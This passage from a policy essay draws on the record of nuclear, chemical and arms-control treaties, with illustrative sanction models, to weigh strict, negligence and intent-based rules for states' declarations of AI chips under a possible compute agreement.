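Under the cutoff suggested earlier for compute declarations, a state loses its discount once the verifying body asks about a site. South Korea would have lost it two years before it confessed. A stricter cutoff could have made the government less willing to confess, in which case inspectors would have had to find the rest on their own.

Egypt's explanation is close to an admission of negligence. Its atomic energy authority told the IAEA in 2004 that it lacked the legal power to control all nuclear material in the country. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2009) published a complaint that the director general's February 2005 report to the Board left this out. A government could hardly excuse itself under a negligence rule by saying it had never given anyone the power to keep proper records, but this fact helped Egypt under the Board's approach because it made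 a weapons program seem less likely. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that Egypt had stopped the activities or put them under monitoring, and that there was no sign of a weapons program.

Inspectors later found particles of highly enriched uranium in samples taken in 2007 and 2008. Egypt thought they had arrived on contaminated transport containers. The agency publicly concluded that the issues in its 2005 report were "no longer outstanding", although it had not yet identified the source of the particles.

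In Iran's case, the Board took almost two years to find non-compliance after it had the facts. The director general reported in November 2003 that Iran had concealed many aspects of its nuclear activities. Iran had just agreed with France, Germany and the United Kingdom to suspend enrichment and sign the stricter protocol, and the Board held back. A second European agreement followed in 2004 and collapsed in 2005. The Board found Iran in non-compliance that September, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006.

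The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) dates the agency's final assessment of the outstanding questions to December 2015, thirteen years after the investigation began. New questions about undeclared material followed. In June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day. Israel had considered such an attack for years, so the finding was hardly its cause, but a government that fears being formally found in breach could still cite the timing.

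Libya received the mildest treatment of any state that had admitted seeking a bomb. The Board praised its cooperation in the same resolution that found it in non-compliance, and the United States lifted sanctions within months. Goldschmidt takes this as proof that a finding of non-compliance need not carry a penalty. Libya is also the clearest nuclear case of a state that had meant to deceive but was barely penalized because it came forward, though it did so after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States.

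### Missing plutonium in Japan and Britain

The largest accounting discrepancies led to no finding. In January 2003, Japan said that its reprocessing plant at Tokai, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, had produced 206 kilograms less than expected since 1977. This was about 3 percent of the total, or enough for some 25 bombs by the IAEA's measure. Japan then recalculated how much plutonium had gone into waste, had decayed or had never existed, and reduced the gap to 59 kilograms, still enough for about seven bombs by the same measure. The IAEA had worked on the problem with Japan for years and treated it as a weakness in measurement.

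Japan left 640 kilograms of plutonium out of the yearly totals it publishes through the IAEA, an omission that became known in 2014. The plutonium was in fuel that an operator had loaded into a reactor and then removed unused. Japanese officials had assumed that fuel in a reactor didn't count. Inspectors knew where the plutonium was, so Japan had made an error in a public declaration but had not lost control of the material. A state would make a similar error if it left chips off its register because they were installed in a machine that was switched off.

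At Sellafield in England, the operator's accounts for 2003-04 were short by about 30 kilograms of plutonium. The operator said in February 2005 that the shortfall existed only on paper. Two months later, staff found that a broken pipe at another stage of the process had been leaking dissolved fuel into a sealed chamber for months. The leaked liquid contained some 160 kilograms of plutonium. A court later fined the operator £500,000 for breaking safety rules. Britain may legally have nuclear weapons, so nobody had much reason to suspect it of secretly diverting the plutonium.

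These figures are far larger than the 200 milligrams in South Korea, so the amount alone did not decide how seriously the agency took an error. Japan's and Britain's plutonium was in declared plants that inspectors knew, and South Korea's experiments were not. Still, a diversion would be easy to hide in a plant whose accounts are regularly off by many kilograms. Japan benefited from a reputation for openness that the measurements couldn't confirm.

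### Chemical stocks and missile counts

The Chemical Weapons Convention also relies on declarations. The OPCW, an international body in The Hague, checks them. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American attack, after a massacre with the nerve agent sarin. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW experts soon found gaps in the declaration. Over the following years Syria amended it more than fifteen times, often after inspectors confronted the government with samples or documents, and some of the new explanations contradicted old ones.

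Syria could, in effect, correct its declaration any number of times without penalty. The other members suspended its voting rights in 2021, after almost eight years, but they did so because it had not met demands that followed a finding that it had used chemical weapons. A complete declaration was only one of those demands. Syria's record is a good argument for a correction charge that rises once inspectors have found the problem.

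Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas, but concealed several hundred artillery shells and other munitions filled with the same agent. The government that replaced Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 reported them, inspectors confirmed the report, and nobody penalized the new government. This fits the earlier model, in which a government that inherits a hidden stock has little to gain from staying silent about it.

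Libya was hiding chemical shells while the IAEA was praising its nuclear cooperation. An honest correction in one field was therefore weak evidence of honesty in another. This is another reason to keep inspecting a state's other sites after it corrects its own compute declaration.

Under the American and Soviet missile treaties, each side declared its missiles and launchers and checked the other's figures, partly by satellite, and a joint commission discussed doubts in private. In 1976, the Soviet Union had not dismantled all the old launchers it had to remove as new submarines went to sea. Its delegates admitted this in the commission before the Americans raised it. The two sides agreed on a new deadline and on a halt to sea trials of further submarines until the work was done, and the Soviets kept to both. In effect, lateness had a small, fixed consequence, and nobody had to rule on the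 late state's motives.

The START treaties set up similar commissions. In 2018, Russia said it couldn't confirm that the United States had made certain submarine launchers and bombers incapable of carrying nuclear weapons. If the conversions were reversible, the United States was over the New START limit. The treaty's commission discussed the dispute for years without fully resolving it, and both sides kept exchanging data until Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over the war in Ukraine.

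An agreement on compute between the United States and China would resemble these treaties more than it would the IAEA. Neither country could outvote the other, and each could retaliate. A commission that met in private would let a government admit a mistake without giving its rivals at home a scandal. But other states would have to trust what the two had settled between themselves.

### Whether similar errors had similar results

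Goldschmidt calls the decisions on South Korea and Egypt "unfortunate" precedents. He points out that Egypt failed to declare 67 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride, and that Iran had used about 400 kilograms of the same compound in undeclared experiments, which could also be called a small amount. Egypt's defenders noted that some of its work was decades old and had appeared in journals. Goldschmidt answers that parts of the work continued until 2003, and that if publication were an excuse, a state could excuse any secret program by publishing something about it.

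He also thinks politics influenced the outcome. South Korea was then taking part in talks about North Korea's weapons, and a referral would have embarrassed its partners, since the Board had not yet found Iran in non-compliance. Findlay's account supports this. South Korea lobbied hard in Washington, and the American ambassador told the Board that the violation wasn't worth reporting, although the United States wanted Iran referred automatically. Arms Control Law's *2015 IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report* (2016), a post on a legal blog, also accuses the agency of unequal treatment, but says it singled out Iran for discriminatory standards.

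The difference in treatment also has a respectable explanation. Carlson compared seven cases and found undeclared production of bomb-usable material in all of them, though Egypt had not separated any. South Korea and Egypt differed from the other five in that there was no evidence of a weapons purpose, no program with possible weapons-related elements and no plan to produce more. Goldschmidt himself accepts that neither state showed military involvement or a systematic effort at evasion.

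Romania is the best test of whether small errors by friendly states always went unpunished. In 1992 its new government revealed that the communist regime had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium. As in South Korea's case, the amount was trivial, the state reported itself, and it was on good terms with the West. The Board still reported the case to the Security Council, though for information only. One possible reason, from Carlson's comparison, is that Romania's old regime had planned a program with possible weapons-related elements. But a finding against a fallen dictator harmed nobody, whereas South Korea's government would have had to live with one.

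There are too few cases to tell these explanations apart. Findlay's history covers eight states that the agency reported on up to 2015. Five were opponents of the United States when their cases began, and the Board found all five in non-compliance. Of the three friendly states, it found only Romania in non-compliance. If the two states that avoided a finding had been picked at random from the eight, both would have been friendly states 11 percent of the time. Even a much stronger pattern would prove little, because the opponents also had larger programs and mostly cooperated less.

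The size of an error could also be a poor guide to its seriousness. North Korea's first known omissions were fairly small, like South Korea's, but they turned out to be signs of a real weapons program. Ignoring small errors would have meant missing that program, but treating them all as North Korea's were treated would have sent South Korea to the Security Council.

### What discretion achieved

Findlay argues that flexibility has served the agency well. The hard cases are ambiguous, and any definition of non-compliance would lead to new arguments about words such as "significant" and "deliberate". A threat can also work better than a finding of non-compliance. When Egypt sent the agency an insulting letter about the uranium particles, ElBaradei threatened to give the Board a full account of Egyptian incompetence, and Egypt sent a conciliatory letter within days.

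For Iran, the argument for discretion is that it gained time. Carlson writes that Iran's non-compliance was already clear in 2003, but governments feared that a finding would make Iran stop cooperating or leave the treaty, and doubted that the Security Council would agree on a response. They were partly right, since Iran stopped applying the stricter protocol after the referral in 2006, but it stayed in the treaty and inspections continued. Before the referral, it had suspended some enrichment work, though it resumed making and testing centrifuges in 2004. Nobody can know whether an early finding would have stopped the program or led Iran to hide it.

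The delay gave Iran two more years to bargain and, as Goldschmidt complains, inconsistent precedents to cite. The Board took even longer with Syria. Israel bombed a suspected reactor there in 2007, and Syria razed the site and refused to show inspectors the debris, but the Board did not make its finding until 2011. Refusal to cooperate is supposed to be the easy case under paragraph 19, because inspectors can't verify anything and don't need to know why. The rule let the Board act without proof of intent, but only if governments were willing to.

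Discretion probably protected states that had made honest mistakes. Findlay suggests that the Board could keep that benefit with less favoritism by reporting every case of non-compliance to the Security Council, if only for information, however minor or inadvertent it seemed. A compute agreement could go further and publish every discrepancy beyond the error margin, together with the state's explanation, while leaving the penalty to a later decision. Allies might still get lighter penalties, but everyone could compare the allies' errors with those of other states.

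In these cases, governments have accepted a rule that requires no proof of intent, but they still ask about intent when they apply it. The cases can't establish whether such a rule produces more accurate declarations than a fault-based one, because no comparable group of states has been subject to a fault-based rule.

### From plutonium to chips

Some of the excuses that worked for plutonium would be weaker for chips. Japan could plausibly say that its missing plutonium was stuck in waste or had never existed, because the plant had partly estimated the amount coming in. An operator that can't find 10,000 chips couldn't plausibly make either claim.

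Theft and smuggling are more plausible explanations for missing chips than for missing plutonium, however. An H100 cost roughly $30,000 in 2025 and has many possible buyers, while hardly anyone can sell plutonium. If chips worth $30 million disappear from a data center, a government may truthfully blame criminals. Missing chips are therefore weaker evidence of a state's intentions, and a rule based on intent would be even harder to apply to them.

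Chip declarations would also produce far more cases than nuclear declarations have. Nuclear material sits in a limited number of licensed plants, and the eight cases in Findlay's history span about 24 years. If twenty states filed a chip register every quarter and 5 percent of the registers were wrong beyond the error margin, the verifying body would have eight cases in two years. Ambassadors spent months negotiating over South Korea's case, and they could not do that for every wrong register. Most cases would need a routine procedure with deadlines and standard responses, and only the most serious could go to a political body.

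Plutonium that went missing in 1980 would still make a bomb today, but chips age quickly, and a hall of them that someone forgot to declare ten years ago may hold little useful computing power. An agreement could therefore be lenient about old hardware. It has less reason to be lenient about what the chips did in the meantime, since a finished AI model is easy to copy and outlasts the machines that trained it. In the 22 months between the report on Iran and the finding against it, 10,000 H100s could have completed nearly 600 training runs of 10<sup>24</sup> operations each.

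Chip inspectors would also have less evidence after the fact. Uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify years later. The agency found unexplained traces this way in Egypt and Syria, even after Syria had cleared the bombed site. A chip that trained a forbidden model and then returned to ordinary work carries no such trace. The evidence would be in usage logs and power records, which the operator keeps and can delete. Drafters who want to give states an opportunity to explain, as paragraph 19 does, should therefore require those records in advance and count their absence against the state.

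## Willingness to join under each rule

A duty to keep records and answer for missing ones binds only the states that accept it. In the earlier chip example, an honest state under a strict duty expects to lose 1.5 a year to false alarms it can't explain. If membership is otherwise worth 1 a year to that state, joining would leave it 0.5 a year worse off, so it should stay out. Under the intent rule, it would lose only 0.015 a year, so it should join.

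Drafters could keep the strict duty and still persuade this state to join, for example by lowering the sanction. A sanction below 20 brings the state's expected loss under 1, and one above about 18.2 still deters a state that could gain 10 by hiding chips, so a sanction of 19 would do both.

If a wider error margin cut the yearly chance of an unexplained false alarm from 5 to 3 percent, the honest state's expected loss would fall to 0.9. Inspectors would miss more hidden chips, but a sanction of 30 would still deter cheating if inspectors found the chips more than about 36 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent in the original example.

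Drafters could also make it easier to explain a discrepancy. The state in the example has a false alarm in one year out of four and can explain four out of five of these alarms. With more time or better advice, it might explain nine out of ten, which would reduce its expected loss to 0.75. It would still not benefit from cheating unless more than about 40 percent of false explanations succeeded.

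### A state that fears its rival

Other governments may worry more about what a rival is hiding than about false alarms. In this example, a suspicious state gains 4 a year if its rival honors the agreement and loses 6 if the rival cheats. The table compares it with the reluctant state, to which membership is worth 1 whatever the others do. The rival complies whenever the rule makes cheating unprofitable. Under the negligence rule, the accuser can show a lack of care in 60 percent of the hidden clusters that inspectors find, and appears to show it, wrongly, in 20 percent of unexplained false alarms.

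| Rule and sanction | Honest state's yearly loss | Deters the rival? | Reluctant state's net gain | Suspicious state's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, 30 | 7.5 | Barely | −6.5 | −3.5 |
| Unexplained-discrepancy, 30 | 1.5 | Yes | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Unexplained-discrepancy, 19 | 0.95 | Barely | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Negligence, 30 | 0.3 | Barely | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Intent, accuser must prove it, 30 | 0.015 | No | 0.985 | −6.015 |
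| Intent, accused must disprove it, 30 | 0.75 | Yes | 0.25 | 3.25 |
| Intent, accuser must prove it, 56 | 0.028 | Barely | 0.972 | 3.972 |

The ordinary intent rule suits the reluctant state best and the suspicious state worst. The suspicious state will accept some false alarms about its own declarations if the others can call a rival's hidden cluster a breach without proving what the rival's officials intended.

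Both states would join under four of the seven versions, which include at least one form of every rule except the absolute one. The intent rule with a sanction of 56 looks best in theory, if governments would actually impose that sanction. The numbers are invented, and no government could reliably quantify its fear of a hidden cluster.

### Honest mistakes and shallow treaties

The burden a strict duty would place on honest states depends on how often they would break it by accident. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that states seldom break treaties deliberately, and that breaches more often occur because the treaty is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to carry it out, or the required changes take time. They treat these causes as "defenses" that can excuse an apparent breach. They concede that nobody can measure how well states comply in general, so their starting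 point is an assumption.

Their best example for compute declarations is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Four years after governments signed it, only about half of the members had fully met their duty to report yearly consumption of these chemicals. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that couldn't collect the data without technical help. Under a strict duty with a serious penalty, about half the members would have been in breach, mostly because their statistical offices were weak.

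Rich countries can lack capacity too. Chayes and Chayes note that Iraq's nuclear weapons program bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where governments presumably had the most will and ability to control such exports. A government that can't keep track of its exporters may not know about every data center full of AI chips either.

Chayes and Chayes would rather help states and question them than punish them. They expect that making a state explain suspicious conduct will separate the few willful violations from the honest failures. Their approach is close to the unexplained-discrepancy rule with a very low penalty. They add that governments often dismiss missing reports as "technical" because reporting is not central to most treaties. Reporting would be central to a compute agreement, so governments would probably be less forgiving.

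In the main reply, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) suspect that states comply so well because most treaties require little of them. They compare this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces. The school board could not then judge the value of rehearsing by counting mistakes.

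Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) call a treaty deep if it requires states to depart far from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties make cheating more tempting, so they need harsher punishment. In the paper's model of two countries that cut tariffs, the threat of a two-period trade war can support a cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of a permanent one can't support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

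The depth of a compute agreement also affects which rule it needs. With a sanction of 30, the net deterrent in the chip example is about 5.4 under the intent rule and 16.5 under the unexplained-discrepancy rule. If states only had to report their chips and could own as many as they liked, a state might gain 2 by hiding some, and either rule would deter it. A cap far below what states had planned to build might raise the gain to 10, and then only the unexplained-discrepancy rule would deter hiding. Neither rule would deter it if the gain were 20.

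Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade treaty, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling. When governments agreed to deeper cuts to trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made rulings and retaliation automatic unless every member objected. Downs and colleagues believe the deeper cuts would have been impossible otherwise. GATT had also long let a country complain when another member's measure deprived it of benefits, "whether or not" the measure broke the rules. Governments can evidently accept consequences without fault, at least when the consequence is losing trade concessions.

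Both sides of this debate cite oil tankers in support. For more than twenty years, treaties limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and crews often ignored the limits because hardly anyone could check. In 1978, governments instead required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and almost all shipowners complied. Chayes and Chayes stress that inspectors could easily see the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. Ports could check for the certificate without considering the captain's motives. A compute agreement could similarly apply its strictest duty to something equally visible, such as whether a data center has a working inventory system, and a milder rule to the numbers the system produces.

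The evidence of Downs and colleagues also has gaps, because three arms treaties from the end of the Cold War made deep cuts with no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so the cuts may have departed less from its plans than they appear to. That is plausible, but a similar explanation could be used to defend almost any theory against a few cases that don't fit it.

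They also suggest admitting only states that will rarely need to break the rules. A small group of states that keep good records could adopt a strict duty at once. Selective membership suits trade agreements better than compute agreements, because a cap on AI chips would have little effect if a country with a large share of them did not join.

### Holding out for a better rule

States would have to negotiate the rule before deciding whether to join under it. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that almost every attempt at cooperation involves a bargaining problem and an enforcement problem, and that the two interact. In his model, two states prefer either of two deals to no deal, but disagree about which is better. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in.

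The choice between a strict and a fault-based duty could easily lead to a contest in which each state holds out for the version it prefers. A state with excellent records would favor a strict duty, and one with a chaotic chip market would favor a duty that requires proof of intent. Suppose an agreement is worth 1 a year in total, one version splits this 60–40 and the other 40–60, and each state loses 0.1 a year without an agreement. If neither gives in at once, the average delay under Fearon's formula is four years when states discount the future by 5 percent a year, and two years when they discount it by 10 percent.

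Patient states are therefore slower to agree, but they are also easier to hold to an agreement because they care more about future punishment. Fearon finds that states delay less if the deal will apply for only a limited time, because they have less to win by waiting. Negotiators could therefore adopt one rule on fault for the first two years and promise to review it. The agreement itself should not expire so soon, or states would have less to lose by cheating near the end.

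Flexibility can also make signing easier. The political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner have modeled escape clauses in trade agreements, which let a government temporarily suspend an obligation if it accepts a penalty set in advance. Governments that can't foresee political pressure at home find such an agreement easier to accept. The penalty has to be high enough that they don't use the clause all the time, but low enough that they use it rather than leave the agreement. Downs and colleagues describe a similar compromise more critically, saying that leaders keep penalties low so that they can break the rules when it suits them.

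An escape clause in a compute agreement might let a state file a rough register for one quarter, for example after two large cloud companies merge. In return, the state would pay a charge and accept extra inspections. The clause should not suspend inspections, because a forbidden training run may take only a day or two.

### When the explanation is a secret

A state may want to clear its name and still refuse to explain a discrepancy, because the true explanation may be secret. To show that an undeclared hall of chips was doing innocent work, it would have to reveal what the chips were running, which might be the analysis of intercepted messages or the design of a submarine.

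Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, see this conflict as the main obstacle to arms control. A deal needs enough transparency to catch cheating, but inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting side could gain by using the information in an attack or an arms race. In their model, if inspections revealed nothing of military value beyond whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, even with a state strongly tempted to cheat. If inspections reveal too much else, no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

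Their starkest case is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the 2003 war. A verifying body that treats silence as proof of a hidden cluster could make the same mistake.

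According to Coe and Vaynman, Britain resisted inspections between the world wars that would have exposed its military weaknesses, so governments mainly limited large warships, which spies could count. That explanation doesn't fit well with evidence from Downs and colleagues, who cite a historian's finding that the United States failed to detect most Japanese violations of the naval treaty. One Japanese cruiser was 20 percent larger than announced. Spies were evidently better at counting ships than at estimating their size. A count of data centers could likewise be right while their declared capacity was wrong.

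In Coe and Vaynman's model, inspectors sometimes miss cheating but never report it where there is none. False alarms would make the conflict worse, because each one gives an honest state a reason to open a site it would rather keep closed. In the chip example, the state explains a false alarm in one year out of five. If each explanation reveals secrets worth 5, this adds 1 a year to its loss of 1.5. If explaining would reveal secrets worth more than 30, the state will keep quiet and accept the sanction.

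A strict duty with a fixed sanction at least lets a state accept the sanction to protect a secret, while still ensuring that it gains nothing by cheating. The evidence needed under an intent rule, such as officials' messages, may be more sensitive than anything in the data center. A secretive government might therefore prefer the strict duty, but only if the fixed sanction is the only consequence of silence. It would be much less willing to join if other states could also presume from its silence that it had trained a forbidden model. The chips would still have to be monitored from then on, because otherwise a state could accept the sanction and keep them hidden.

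In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) lists what monitoring of large training runs could reveal: how quickly a country can mobilize computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organizes its training. Better AI makes this problem worse because it can extract more from the same records, including those inspectors stored years earlier. Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads states to share less, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Skeptics at home then use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which increases the fear of spying.

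His remedy is partly technical. Monitoring systems should separate information about whether a state complied from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected. He doubts that anyone has yet shown this to work against a hostile government.

Even with good data on measurement errors, choosing an error margin for chips would be partly a political judgment about how much doubt a government should accept. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were judgments of this kind, and no seismologist had calculated either. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

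Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. For declarations, they would have to settle whether motive matters, how large a discrepancy must be to count, and what happens when a state declines to explain. Settling this early lets a reluctant state calculate its risk and means a suspicious one needn't fear a new argument about intent each time. It also matters because an inquiry into motive would often end after someone has copied the model, and Daley points out that detecting a forbidden run that late gives no warning.

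Some states might refuse to join under any rule. Daley writes that a country that expects its lead in AI to become permanent has no incentive to accept monitoring that warns its rivals. Such a country would lose by joining even if there were no false alarms. Vaynman argues in a recent book that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make possible agreements that rivals had previously avoided. Whether a state joins may therefore depend more on when diplomats ask than on how they word the clause on fault.

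### Open and closed societies

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States would obey any AI agreement because its courts enforce treaties, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that China did not. They want the United States to deny chips to China instead. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank skeptical of arms control, published their article.

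Dodge and Hochberg write about deliberate cheating, but their argument also applies to honest mistakes. If an American company forgets to declare a hall of chips, a journalist, a whistleblower or a lawsuit may expose it. A similar mistake in a country without a free press may never be discovered. Suppose the chance of discovery is 40 percent in the open country and 10 percent in the closed one, and neither can explain the error. Under a strict duty with a sanction of 30, the expected sanction is 12 for the open country and 3 for the closed one. An American senator could reasonably ask why the more honest system should face an expected sanction four times as large.

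An intent rule would spare the open country this disadvantage, but it would treat deliberate cheating even more unequally because evidence of intent also leaks more easily from an open government. If accusers could prove intent in 30 percent of the cases they discover in the open country and 5 percent of those in the closed one, a cheat in the open country would be 24 times as likely to be punished. Using factory and shipping records treats the two countries more equally because these records don't depend on a free press, although a country that makes its own chips also keeps many of them itself.

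Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to harm closed states more than open ones, because more of what inspectors would see is secret and the military often runs the relevant sites. Open societies would suffer more than closed ones from exposed mistakes. Nobody has measured whether, for compute, that harm is larger than the harm to closed states from exposed secrets.

Dodge and Hochberg also write that American institutions ruled out any form of cheating on Cold War agreements, which is too generous. Chayes and Chayes describe how the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos in the 1970s, despite a treaty clause against deliberate concealment. Two American aircraft carriers weighed close to 36,000 tons under the naval treaty of the 1920s, which limited them to 33,000.

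The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) also complains that Washington, to protect agreements, is typically reluctant to call out noncompliance and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. A strict duty would remove one excuse for silence, the lack of proof of motive, but not the wish to keep talks alive. Chayes and Chayes recount that presidents sent Congress long lists of alleged Soviet violations in the 1980s but never seriously moved to leave the treaties concerned.

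### What governments have signed

Of 128 arms control agreements that governments accepted from 1817 to 2021, nearly 40 percent had no oversight at all, according to *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* by Wan, Tefera and colleagues. The paper came out of a 2026 workshop of the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research center at Uppsala University, where teams analyzed the Centre's database of agreements. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

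States have accepted different kinds of inspection in bilateral and multilateral treaties. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 33 treaties and finds that the parties to bilateral treaties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases, while multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution almost half the time. It also reports that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspect has a great power as its patron, and therefore proposes that unusual compute readings trigger inspections automatically. Automatic inspections would fit a strict duty well, since no government would have to make an accusation.

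Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. START I, the 1991 nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, scored highest at 58.69, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but the team thinks political balance explains the extremes better than danger does. Two equal rivals could each demand as much access as they gave. The team chose the weights behind the scores, but the gap between these two treaties is too wide for that to matter much. If the team is right about political balance, the United States and China could accept closer checks on each other than a hundred states would accept together.

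None of the six features behind the scores concerns fault, and even a database that recorded it could not show which rules had kept states away, because it would include only signed treaties. Suppose it contained five treaties with strict duties. It would look the same whether governments had discussed such duties twenty times or only six, although strict duties would be a serious obstacle in the first case and hardly an obstacle in the second.

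The treaties that exist are also a biased sample. Fearon notes that states have no reason to negotiate seriously if they expect an agreement to be unenforceable, so proposals with an unworkable rule may never be drafted. States that accept a strict duty probably have good records, so their low error rates would be weak evidence of how other states would perform. Case studies of failed talks, like those by Coe and Vaynman, avoid part of this problem, but theirs examine the fear of spying rather than objections to a rule on fault.

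There are no failed talks on compute declarations to study yet. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither that agreement nor the November understanding on military decisions that Udinmwen reported requires either country to count its chips. The incident channel could still be useful practice, because a government that used it to report its own mistake would learn how the other side reacts before any treaty attached a penalty to mistakes.
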